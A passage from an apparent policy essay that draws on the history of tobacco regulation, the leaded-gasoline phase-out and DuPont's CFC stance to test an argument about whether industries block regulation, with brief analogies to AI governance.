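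Preemption can set a statewide minimum and still let cities go further, but with smoking it typically ruled out stricter local rules. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* reports that no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law of its own at the end of 2001.

### Dates of evidence and control in the United States

The length of the delay depends on which finding is taken as the scientific consensus. In 1957, US Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking "one of the causative factors" of lung cancer (quoted in *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*). The Royal College of Physicians in London published its report in 1962, and the Surgeon General's full report followed in 1964.

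| Year | Evidence or restriction |
|---|---|
| 1950 | A medical journal article confirms the link with lung cancer |
| 1957 | The Surgeon General names smoking as a cause |
| 1964 | The Surgeon General's report sets out the evidence in full |
| 1966 | Packs begin to carry a mild warning |
| 1971 | The ban on radio and television advertising takes effect |
| 1998 | A court settlement raises prices and limits marketing |
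| 2009 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gains authority over cigarettes |
| 2017 | Companies publish corrections of past statements, on a judge's orders |

The settlement came 34 years after the 1964 report, and federal regulation of the product itself came 45 years after it. Some controls have taken even longer. The FDA issued a rule in 2011 requiring pictures of smoking's effects on packs but failed to put it into force. In 2023 the United States still lacked such warnings, which more than 120 countries had adopted.

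The delay was only a partial victory for the industry. Publicity, taxes and local rules had already reduced smoking, from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 24% in 1998. But smoking kills slowly, and many people who started during those decades are still falling ill.

### Why lawsuits succeeded

For decades, smokers sued cigarette companies and collected nothing. The companies could argue that smokers had chosen to smoke and, after 1966, that packs carried a warning. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that federal labelling law blocked many claims that the companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising, though smokers could still sue for fraud.

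In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, tried a different claim. They sued to recover what their states had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The tobacco companies could not answer this claim by arguing that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Private law firms did much of the work for a share of the winnings, and their fees came to $11 billion by a partial count made in 2001. For those firms, the fee worked like one of Olson's selective incentives.

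The states' legal case was weaker than the outcome suggests. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, pointed out that the states had to prove wrongful conduct, and that smokers' early deaths save governments money. Viscusi had estimated that each pack sold added 58 cents to medical costs nationally but saved 24 cents on nursing homes and $1.26 on pensions. With smaller items included, the net saving was 32 cents a pack. Before the companies had argued for any credit for such savings, Mississippi's lawyers called the idea "ghoulish" and asked the court to rule it out. A court dismissed Iowa's case, Alabama refused to file one because its officials thought the theory unsound, and no state's case reached a verdict.

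The threat of a verdict was enough to bring settlements, partly because inaction protects existing policy in a legislature but lets a lawsuit go to trial. The companies had to defeat or settle every suit, and a single attorney general could sue without a legislative vote, or even against the governor's wishes. Mississippi settled as its trial was about to begin, and Minnesota settled before its trial ended.

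Lawsuits also gave the states access to evidence, because a court can order each side to produce its documents before a trial. The companies' files showed that executives had denied what their own scientists believed. Jurors who might have blamed a smoker for ignoring a warning could see that the company had hidden what it knew. Public opinion was already turning against the industry, so the companies had more reason to fear a jury than a decade earlier.

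The contrast between Congress and the courts was sharpest in 1997 and 1998, when Congress considered a national settlement. The bill would have let the FDA regulate cigarettes, and in return the industry wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages. Congress raised the payments required of the companies and removed the protection. The companies withdrew their support and helped to defeat the bill in the Senate, as they had earlier bills, but they still faced the states' lawsuits. Within months, they accepted what *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls a much weaker version of the same deal.

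The states' lawsuits depended on harm that had already happened. Millions of people had fallen ill, and their hospital bills could be added up. Such lawsuits can punish an AI company for damage it has caused, and the fear of them may make it more careful, but they are poorly suited to stopping a model before anyone can show an injury.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

On November 23, 1998, the four largest cigarette makers, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. The other four states had settled separately for $36.8 billion. The companies agreed to pay the 46 states $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying indefinitely. About $7 billion more for anti-smoking education, enforcement and similar purposes brought the total for all 50 states to around $250 billion.

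In return, the states gave up their claims, though smokers kept the right to sue. The companies accepted limits that Congress had never imposed:

- They could no longer aim advertising at young people, use cartoon characters, put up billboards, sell branded merchandise or pay for their brands to appear in films.
- They could sponsor fewer events and could not lobby against measures to reduce smoking by young people.
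- They had to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, as well as a third body that funded research on indoor air.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in a separate government case that the companies had deceived the public for decades. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that her verdict also barred them from re-creating the organizations they had closed. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first ones until November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

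The release of documents began with Minnesota's separate settlement, which put the files from its case online. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 19 million industry documents, many of which the companies released because of settlements. Anyone suing a cigarette company could then use evidence that had taken years and large sums to extract. The industry could have replaced the lobby it lost when the Tobacco Institute closed, had the judge allowed it, but it could not take back the documents.

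The agreement also protected the companies that signed it by creating a barrier to entry of the kind Stigler described. To share in the money, each state had to pass a law requiring manufacturers outside the settlement to pay a matching amount per pack into a fund. Even a company that had never sold a cigarette before 1998 had to pay, and it could reclaim the money after 25 years only by showing that it had done nothing wrong. Viscusi and Hersch observed that the maker of a completely safe cigarette would also owe the fee.

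The fee stopped newcomers from undercutting the signatories by the full amount of the settlement, but it didn't keep them out of the market. Philip Morris had a 49% share in both 1998 and 2005, but small makers of discount cigarettes gained share. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The cigarette market scored 3,327 in 1998 and 3,336 in 2005, but R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson merged in between, which by itself would have raised the score. If the two are counted as one company throughout, the score fell from 4,066 in 1997 to 3,336 in 2005.

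### Who paid for the settlement

A one-time fine for past misconduct falls mainly on shareholders, because in a competitive market a firm that raised its price to recover the fine would lose customers to a rival that owed less. The settlement instead tied the payments to the number of cigarettes sold, so each additional pack cost more to sell. New companies had to pay as well, so no one could easily undercut the signatories, and the signatories could pass the cost on to smokers.

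Viscusi and Hersch estimate that all the state settlements together cost 40 cents a pack. The average pack cost $2.175 before the payments, so they raised the price by 18.4%, or about $146 a year for someone who smoked a pack a day. Earlier research had found that a 1% price rise reduces cigarette sales by 0.4% to 0.7%, which implies that sales would fall by 7% to 13%. Another study they cite estimated that the settlement reduced smoking by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among older adults.

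Prices may have risen by more than the payments required. *Public Policy and Market Competition*, an economics article, examined what it calls a large and unexpected price increase after the settlement. Its statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that the companies were coordinating their prices. This is weaker than evidence of collusion because the test assumed that firms had perfect foresight, but it suggests that the settlement did not make them compete harder.

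The price rise fell most heavily on poorer smokers. Gravelle (1998) had warned Congress in *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* that tobacco taxes are regressive, taking a larger share of income from people who earn less. Smokers also had the most to gain in health. *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, a study of Massachusetts by Gruber, Hartman and colleagues, valued the health benefits at $65 billion, far more than the state received in payments. States came to rely on the payments, which gave them a stake in the industry's survival.

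The marketing limits led the companies to cut newspaper, magazine and outdoor advertising sharply and to raise spending on promotional payments and price discounts from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005, in 2005 dollars. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* reports that the industry spent more than $7.5 billion on US marketing in 2019, over 93% of it on payments to hold down prices.

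Cigarette companies' share prices rose on signs of a settlement because investors wrongly expected it to end the worst of the legal danger. Before the settlement the companies had never paid an individual smoker's claim, but afterward juries began awarding huge sums, including $145 billion in a Florida class action. Higher courts overturned that award and one of $10.2 billion in Illinois, but some Florida smokers then won their own cases.

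### The WHO convention and Article 5.3

The settlement applied only in the United States, but cigarette companies sell worldwide. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it came into force in February 2005. By 2019, 181 countries had joined. The treaty covers taxes, advertising, health warnings, smoke-free places, smuggling and help for people who want to quit.

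Article 5.3 obliges governments, within the limits of their own law, to keep the "commercial and other vested interests" of tobacco companies from shaping smoking policy. *Tobacco industry accountability* quotes the full text. Guidelines that the member governments approved in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when necessary and to do so openly, to refuse partnerships with it, and to avoid conflicts of interest. They also advise against giving special privileges to tobacco companies, including state-owned ones. Most lobbying rules, by contrast, require disclosure but do not restrict access.

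Countries have been slow to follow the treaty's guidelines on industry interference. By 2025, 102 had reported at least one measure in line with them, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a study of Indian states. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* cites earlier research which found that governments had implemented only 16% of the recommendations and that 6% of the treaty's members had introduced more than half. Bialous (2019), in *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour*, concluded that the treaty and guidelines had not fully stopped the industry from interfering.

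Tobacco policy tends to be weaker where officials deal more with the industry. For the *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, Assunta and Dorotheo (2015) asked correspondents in seven Southeast Asian countries to score their governments, and ranked Brunei as having the least interference and Indonesia the most. Countries with more unnecessary contact between officials and the industry also had more industry influence on policy. A later 30-country comparison found that higher interference went with weaker controls and more daily smoking. These scores depend on the respondents' judgment, and they cannot show whether interference or weak policy came first. A government that wants to protect its tobacco growers may both welcome lobbyists and reject strict laws.

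### Evidence on whether the convention reduced smoking

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, collected cigarette consumption figures for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015, covering more than 95% of the world's cigarettes. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a continued fall after 2003 would prove nothing. They tested whether the fall sped up. In simplified form, their first model is

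Δyₜ = α + βt + λDₜ + δDₜ(t − 2003),

where Δyₜ is the change in cigarettes per adult from one year to the next, and Dₜ is 0 up to 2003 and 1 afterwards. If the treaty had accelerated the decline, λ (a one-time shift) or δ (a gradual one) would be negative. For the world as a whole, λ was about +24 cigarettes, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 49, and δ was +1.7, with an interval from −3 to 7. Neither differs clearly from zero, and neither points towards a faster decline.

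Their second model predicted consumption after 2003 from each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. It also showed no worldwide acceleration, but results differed by country income. By 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that companies facing stricter rules in rich countries may have moved their marketing and lobbying to poorer ones. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable, could also explain the increase.

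Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favorable result by looking at young people, who are more likely than older adults to start smoking and to respond to prices. They compared smoking trends before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. After ten years there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than the earlier trend implied, a drop of 15.5%. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the true reduction could be close to zero.

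Tax policy seems to have mattered more than ratification alone. In the 23 countries where tax's share of the cigarette price rose by at least 10 percentage points, smoking among under-25s was about 22% below the earlier trend, compared with 7% in countries with smaller increases or none. Governments that raise taxes sharply probably enforce other measures too, as Paraje and colleagues acknowledged, so taxes may not account for all of the reduction.

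The two studies also differ on where the treaty worked. Hoffman's team found the improvement in rich countries, whereas Paraje's found the largest gains in the poorest and a slower decline in youth smoking in rich ones. Hoffman's team measured cigarettes smoked by all adults and Paraje's measured smoking among the young, but a strong effect should have appeared in roughly the same places in both. Because nearly every country joined, researchers have few non-members to compare with. The evidence supports national measures such as high taxes and smoke-free laws more firmly than it supports the treaty that promotes them.

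### A smaller market that is still profitable

By 2022 only about 12% of American adults smoked, less than a third of the 1965 share. Worldwide, the number of smokers has grown because population growth has outweighed falling smoking rates. It rose from 720 million in 1980 to almost one billion in 2012, according to *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015*, and Paraje and colleagues put it at 1.1 billion in 2019. Smoking causes more than seven million deaths a year.

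Cigarettes also remain legal. The 2009 law that put them under the FDA, passed with Philip Morris's support, bars the agency from banning them or requiring makers to remove all the nicotine. The third premise of the blocking argument, that organized money usually stops or weakens restrictions, is only partly true of tobacco. The companies delayed most restrictions for decades and avoided a ban, but they failed to keep their customers or to prevent the higher prices and marketing limits they had long resisted.

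Higher prices are also the main reason the business is still profitable. If a company sells 10% fewer packs but earns 20% more on each one, its profit rises by 8%. Companies can raise prices because most addicted customers keep buying, and because the payments required of newcomers limit how far a rival can undercut the established brands. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, reported net earnings of about $8 billion for 2023, after decades of falling cigarette sales in the United States.

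## How an industry splits: leaded gasoline and the catalytic converter

Cigarette makers mostly fought restriction together, as the fourth premise of the blocking argument predicts. The companies behind leaded gasoline started as partners but ended up on opposite sides. Chemical firms made the lead additive, refiners mixed it into gasoline, and carmakers built engines that relied on it. By the mid-1970s the carmakers needed unleaded fuel, and by early 1983 some of the largest refiners were in court defending a strict limit on lead in gasoline. The US government had just tightened that limit under a president who had promised to cut regulation.

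### Why refiners added lead

A gasoline engine gets more power from its fuel if it compresses the fuel more before igniting it. But under high pressure, ordinary gasoline tends to ignite too early, which makes the engine knock. Octane measures how well a fuel resists knocking. Refiners can raise it with expensive equipment or an additive. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) under Thomas Midgley discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon, at a cost of about a penny, stopped the knock.

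*ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) uses company archives to show that GM had studied ethyl alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and that refiners already sold gasoline blended with benzene. GM's researchers preferred lead because they expected to make more money from it. One of them, Thomas Midgley, calculated in 1923 that leaded fuel could take a fifth of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, later Exxon, formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. DuPont, which owned part of GM, manufactured it. A carmaker, an oil company and a chemical company therefore all gained when drivers bought leaded gasoline.

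### How the companies contained the alarm of the 1920s

In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Five of them died within a week. Others had died at GM and DuPont plants over the previous year, but nobody outside the companies had connected the deaths. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

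The companies blamed the workers for carelessness and insisted the diluted fuel was safe. Days after the Bayway deaths, the US Bureau of Mines published a study that found little danger from exhaust fumes. GM's contract with the Bureau gave the company control over the results and when they came out. At a Public Health Service conference in May 1925, company officials said they had no alternative to lead, and Frank Howard of Standard Oil compared it to "a gift from heaven". The organizers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but dropped those presentations and ended the conference after one day. Four months later, Howard wrote privately to GM's head of research that benzene blends prevented knock as well as leaded gasoline or better.

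A committee of medical experts reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. It based this on a small number of garage and filling station workers whose exposure had been brief. The committee warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and asked the government to keep investigating, but the government did not. For the next forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold of 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. The lead industry had less need than cigarette companies did to pay scientists to dispute independent findings, because hardly any independent researchers were studying the question.

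Clair Patterson, a geochemist, reopened the debate over leaded gasoline from outside the field. He was trying to estimate the age of the earth and kept finding lead contamination in his samples. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times the natural amount of lead. He lost research funding as a result, and oil industry members of a board at his university pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later work on ice cores and ocean sediments supported his findings.

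### The converter changes what carmakers need

GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to a small Virginia paper company in 1962, so GM no longer profited directly from the additive. According to Kovarik, GM had been working on catalytic converters for at least four years by then, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the converter prompted the sale.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered a 90% cut in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from car exhaust. GM thought a catalytic converter was the best way to comply. The converter's platinum coating speeds up the reactions that turn pollutants into less harmful gases, but lead in the exhaust ruins the platinum. Once carmakers had chosen converters, they could not sell new cars unless buyers could find unleaded gasoline, so they needed a restriction that their former partners opposed.

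In January 1973, in one of two rules it issued that year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but small filling stations to offer an unleaded grade and banned leaded fuel from cars with converters. The EPA based this rule on the damage that lead did to converters, so it did not have to prove that lead harmed people. Many of the nation's oil companies challenged the rule, as Judge J. Skelly Wright noted in a 1974 opinion, and lost.

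The health rule was harder to put in place. In November 1973, after a court gave the EPA thirty days to decide, the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in their gasoline from an average of about 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 grams in 1975 and, in steps, to 0.5 grams in 1979. Refiners and additive makers were still on the same side at this stage, and the National Petroleum Refiners Association sued the agency together with four chemical companies, Ethyl, DuPont, PPG and Nalco.

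The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict an additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". The challengers argued that this required proof that gasoline lead caused actual harm on its own. Such proof was almost impossible to find, because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and no one can tell the sources apart once the lead is in the blood. A three-judge panel sided with the industry in December 1974, but the full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority held that a significant risk of harm was enough and that the agency could consider gasoline lead as one part of people's total exposure. The ruling made scientific doubt, which had served cigarette makers well, much less useful to the lead industry. Additive makers now had to show that the risk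 was insignificant, or at least that the agency had no reasonable basis for its view.

The EPA postponed its limits several times, and large refiners began to meet the average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon only in October 1980. Congress had given small refiners until October 1982. Until then, the smallest of them could use up to 2.65 grams per gallon, more than the average before regulation.

To make up the lost octane, refiners could run their existing equipment harder, but in time they had to buy more. One option was isomerization, which rearranges the molecules in light gasoline to raise its octane. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, put the minimum price of a unit that could process 5,000 barrels a day at about $2.6 million in 1986. Larger and more sophisticated refineries were more likely to install one, and tighter lead limits encouraged more refineries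 to do so. The equipment had little use except to produce octane. Economists call this asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value if its owner can't use it for its present purpose. Refiners who had paid to replace lead would lose part of the return on that spending if their competitors could go back to using it.

### The reversal of 1981 and 1982

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced that it would review the lead limits. Additive makers told the EPA that the agency no longer needed limits because lead would disappear as older cars wore out. Small refiners had a more urgent reason to ask for relief. Federal price controls had subsidized them through the 1970s, and the number of US refineries had grown from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. Reagan ended the controls in 1981, as the small refiners' October 1982 deadline for cutting lead approached. Thriftway, a small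 refinery in New Mexico, asked EPA administrator Anne Gorsuch for a meeting and relief from the limit.

On February 22, 1982, the agency asked for comments on whether to relax the 0.5-gram limit, either for all refiners or only for small ones. It also proposed to suspend the small refiners' deadline indefinitely. It did not yet propose a new limit, but everyone involved expected a weaker rule.

Newell and Rogers (2003) report in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that most of the refining industry at first supported rescinding the limits. Several large companies then realized that they would do better if the limits stayed and the small refiners' exemptions ended, because they were already paying to comply. EPA analysts later estimated that lead was worth somewhat less than 2 cents a gallon to a refiner. Assuming a figure of 1.5 cents, a refinery that sold a million gallons a day without lead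 would have costs about $5.5 million a year higher than a rival of the same size that could still use it, in a business where drivers choose by price.

In *Leading the Charge*, Loeb also attributed the refiners' change of side to their investments, but he listed public opinion first. The public strongly opposed deregulation. Of the hundreds of comments the EPA received, all 60 from independent health professionals and all 32 from state and local governments opposed a looser limit, and many of the health professionals asked for a tighter one.

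They could cite new evidence, including a national survey in which the Centers for Disease Control measured lead in Americans' blood from 1976 to 1980. Over those years the lead used in gasoline fell from 105,000 tons per half-year to 50,000 tons, and average blood lead fell almost in step, from 16 micrograms per deciliter to less than 10. The share of young children at or above 30 micrograms, then the recognized danger point, fell from 4.65% to 2.07%. Lead from food and paint had not dropped sharply, so neither could explain the decline. Blood lead also rose each summer, when people drove more, and researchers found two to three times as much lead in the soil of city front yards as in back yards.

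In August 1982 the EPA reversed course and proposed a stricter limit of 1.1 grams per gallon for large refiners and a looser one of 2.5 grams for small refiners. In October it set the limit at 1.1 grams for all refiners but gave small ones until July 1983 to comply. Like the large refiners, the EPA objected that a looser limit would give small refiners a competitive advantage and would mainly reward the few that had not yet invested.

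The EPA's new limit of 1.1 grams per gallon applied only to leaded gasoline, whereas the old limit of 0.5 grams was an average over all the gasoline a refiner made, leaded and unleaded. If 45% of a refiner's output was leaded, the two limits were equally strict, because an overall average of 0.5 grams allowed about 1.1 grams in each leaded gallon. If the leaded share fell to 20%, the old limit would allow 2.5 grams in each leaded gallon, while the new one would still allow 1.1. The EPA expected the change to reduce lead use in 1990 from 38.8 billion grams to 16.2 billion, or by 58%.

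Thirteen small refiners challenged the new rule in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1983). No large refiner challenged the limit. Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon (a co-owner of Ethyl until 1962) filed a joint brief supporting the agency, and environmental and consumer groups also intervened on its side. The judges criticized the agency as "sloppy" for failing to explain on health grounds why it had chosen 1.1 grams instead of some other number, but they found other reasons to accept the figure and upheld the limit.

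### Lead credits

The administration still had to offer the relief it had promised, so it let refiners trade lead credits. EPA analysts had suggested the idea earlier and found little support for it. Under the trading rule, a group of refiners could meet the limit on average even if some of them exceeded it. For example, suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. A large refiner that makes 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline at 0.8 grams per gallon uses 30 million grams less than the limit allows. It can sell that difference as credits to a small refiner that makes 50 million gallons at 1.7 grams per gallon and is 30 million grams over. Together they average exactly 1.1 grams. At a cent a gram, about the highest price before 1985, the small refiner would pay $300,000 and could put off buying new equipment.

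From 1985, refiners could also save unused credits for later, which helped them prepare for much lower limits. The dates below apply to most refiners.

| From | Limit in grams of lead per gallon |
|---|---|
| October 1980 | 0.5, averaged over all gasoline |
| November 1982 | 1.1, leaded gasoline only |
| July 1985 | 0.5, leaded gasoline only |
| January 1986 | 0.1, leaded gasoline only |
| January 1996 | Lead banned in fuel for road vehicles |

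The EPA estimated that the reduction to 0.1 grams would cost $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion, both in 1983 dollars. About $5.9 billion of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, the newest part of the evidence. Without the blood pressure benefits, the total was still about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. This included $600 million in avoided medical care and remedial teaching for children, and $1.1 billion in lower maintenance and fuel costs for drivers.

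Refiners traded actively. Credits rose from about 7% of the lead they used in the third quarter of 1983 to more than half in the second quarter of 1987. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that trading and saving credits cut the industry's costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but the estimate is rough because the EPA did not collect prices. The EPA had predicted that saved credits alone would cut costs by up to $226 million. Refiners saved 10.6 billion grams of credits, above the EPA's predicted maximum of 9.1 billion, so the actual reduction was probably larger.

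The system also drew in large service stations, which found that adding alcohol to leaded gasoline reduced the lead in each gallon and earned them credits to sell. The agency had planned for reports from about 250 refineries, but by early 1986 it was also receiving them from about 600 of these blenders, and many of the reports were full of errors. Some refiners claimed credits for gasoline they had never made. After the agency began auditing refiners it suspected of cheating, it proposed more than $54 million in penalties in 1987 alone.

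Even with trading, small refiners remained opposed, as did the additive makers, and they had some grounds for suspicion. The EPA had set a temporary limit of 1.9 grams for small refiners from November 1982, on the theory that they could buy whatever credits they needed. According to ELR's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a digest of the court's order, the judges struck this limit down partly because the agency had little evidence that an untested market would develop quickly enough. But credits left small refiners better off than the same limit would have without trading, and Loeb considered the consensus that trading made possible more important than the money it saved. Trading allowed an administration committed to deregulation to present a stricter rule as a flexible one. Gorman and Solomon (2002), in *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*, noted that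 by the late 1980s regulators were considering a similar program for sulfur dioxide from power plants.

### Converter, health evidence or investment

Newell and Rogers credited the limits on refiners with about 36% of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing older cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel, so by that measure the converter accounts for nearly two-thirds of the decline. The converter was probably more important than that, because it also made unleaded gasoline available nationwide before the government did much about lead's health effects, and it helped cause the drop in lead use that made the blood survey so convincing.

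Older cars could still burn leaded gasoline, though, and the additive makers were counting on that. Newell and Rogers calculated that the limits on lead and the new cars together achieved by 1981 a reduction that new cars alone would have achieved only around 1987. The health evidence mattered more for the limits, because it gave the EPA its legal authority and was the main justification for the reduction to 0.1 grams. Evidence alone had not been enough in the 1920s, when doctors warned of the danger and the industry was united against them. But their warnings were based largely on harm to workers, and nobody had yet measured lead's effect on the general public.

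The refiners' investments had a narrower effect. Earlier regulation had prompted most of them, since a refiner that had never faced the 0.5-gram limit would have had less reason to spend the money. Health professionals and state governments unanimously supported the old limit, so the EPA might have kept it even if every refiner had objected. The large refiners' support probably mattered most to the decision to end the small refiners' exemption, where the agency's reasoning closely matched their interests. It also meant that the new rule's opponents in court were small companies without the money or standing of a company like Exxon.

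At first the limits on lead hurt both refiners and additive makers, as the fourth premise assumes, and they sued together. Their interests diverged once some refiners had paid to comply. An early, modest rule can change an industry's interest before a government considers a stricter rule or a repeal, whereas Becker's and Peltzman's models treat that interest as fixed while a rule is under debate. Delay and exemptions leave the interest unchanged. The small refiners whom Congress had excused until 1982 were still asking for relief when their exemption ran out.

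### Sales abroad until 2021

The additive makers had no reason to change sides, because replacing lead meant replacing their product. DuPont, which later supported limits on its own ozone-depleting CFCs, had fought the lead limits in court. The U.S. market shrank from a peak of about 200,000 tons of lead a year to less than 2,000 in 1995, and after the 1996 ban only uses such as aircraft, racing cars and farm equipment remained. Average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

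Manufacturers kept selling the additive in other countries. The World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out in 1996 and estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. Most of Europe had ended sales by 2000, and in 2001 representatives of 25 sub-Saharan African countries agreed on a plan to do the same. Exxon welcomed the plan. Iraq and Jordan were among the countries still using leaded gasoline in 2005. Innospec, a manufacturer of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to win contracts.

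The slower pace abroad had several causes, including poverty, and no study cited here separates their effects. But the American case suggests one explanation, which is that a restriction gains allies when some powerful firms need it or have already paid to comply. Few companies had either reason to want lead removed in countries where people mostly drove older cars without converters and refineries had not yet invested in other sources of octane. Health officials there had to make the case largely without business support, against lead additive sellers who had no substitute to offer refiners. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for ordinary cars, in July 2021, 98 years after it first went on sale in the United States.

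## Firms that back regulation of their own products: CFCs, cigarettes and AI

Texaco and Exxon went to court to defend a lead limit that they had already paid to meet. Some companies have gone further and supported restrictions on products that still earned them money. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, announced its support for international limits on them. Philip Morris supported the law that put cigarettes under federal regulation in 2009, and since 2023 the heads of several frontier labs have asked governments to regulate AI. If this support is sincere, it casts serious doubt on the blocking argument's fourth premise, that the industry stays united against restraint, but the premise still largely holds if the companies are backing mild rules to prevent strict ones.

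### Three motives that look alike

A company can have at least three reasons to support a rule that seems to hurt it. It may expect to profit from a substitute, because the rule forces customers to replace a cheap old product with an expensive new one. It may want to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule adds 2 cents a unit to a large firm's costs and 5 cents to a small competitor's, and the market price rises by 5 cents because the small firm can't sell for less. The large firm then earns 3 cents more on each unit it sells. Finally, the company's executives may believe that the product does harm.

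Sincere executives would often still ask for a law instead of acting alone, because a company that restrains itself loses customers to less careful rivals and the harm continues anyway. So all three motives can lead a chief executive to make the same request to a committee, and one company can have all of them at once.

In his 1983 magazine article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle explained why self-interested and sincere people so often support the same law. In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He named his theory after laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because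 they remove the legal competition for a day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

The two groups need not meet. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), wrote that politicians need both the moral argument, which lets voters feel good about the law, and money from those who profit. Baptists also help monitor enforcement, which benefits the bootleggers. His theory fits poorly with the lobbying data, in which sides that mixed business with citizen groups did worse than either type did without the other. This may be because those were open alliances, and Yandle's coalitions usually are not. But he mostly chose laws that had passed, so his cases can't show how often such coalitions fail. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist who had worked in government, adds that the moral arguments that succeed vary dramatically between administrations.

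Yandle thought that the details of a rule reveal who profits from it. Bootleggers want less competition and as much drinking as ever, so they would never support a ban on drinking itself. He listed several clues, including stricter limits for new plants than for old ones and grandfather clauses, which exempt whatever is already in place. His clues suggest three tests:

- Does the rule bind its backer? A rule that requires only what the company already does costs it almost nothing.
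- Does it exempt small rivals? A company that hopes to burden its competitors has little reason to spare them.
- Does it cost the backer revenue? Profit from a substitute, or from a competitor's exit, shows up here, sometimes years later.

None of these tests is reliable alone. In the early 1990s the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl, so the rules did constrain it. But they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's earnings in the first quarter of 1992 were 81% higher than a year earlier. The third test also needs a baseline, because a company that expects a strict rule may support a mild one that loses it money compared with no rule but saves it money compared with the strict one.

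### DuPont and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

The General Motors laboratories that discovered the lead additive also produced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the 1920s. CFCs did not burn, were barely toxic and cost little to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the earth from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer.

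DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements and in Congress that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health (Smith 1998). Meanwhile, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), it asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers reacted sooner, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other brands followed, and in 1978 the EPA banned most aerosol uses. European governments rejected a similar ban, and American manufacturers lost about a fifth of the world market.

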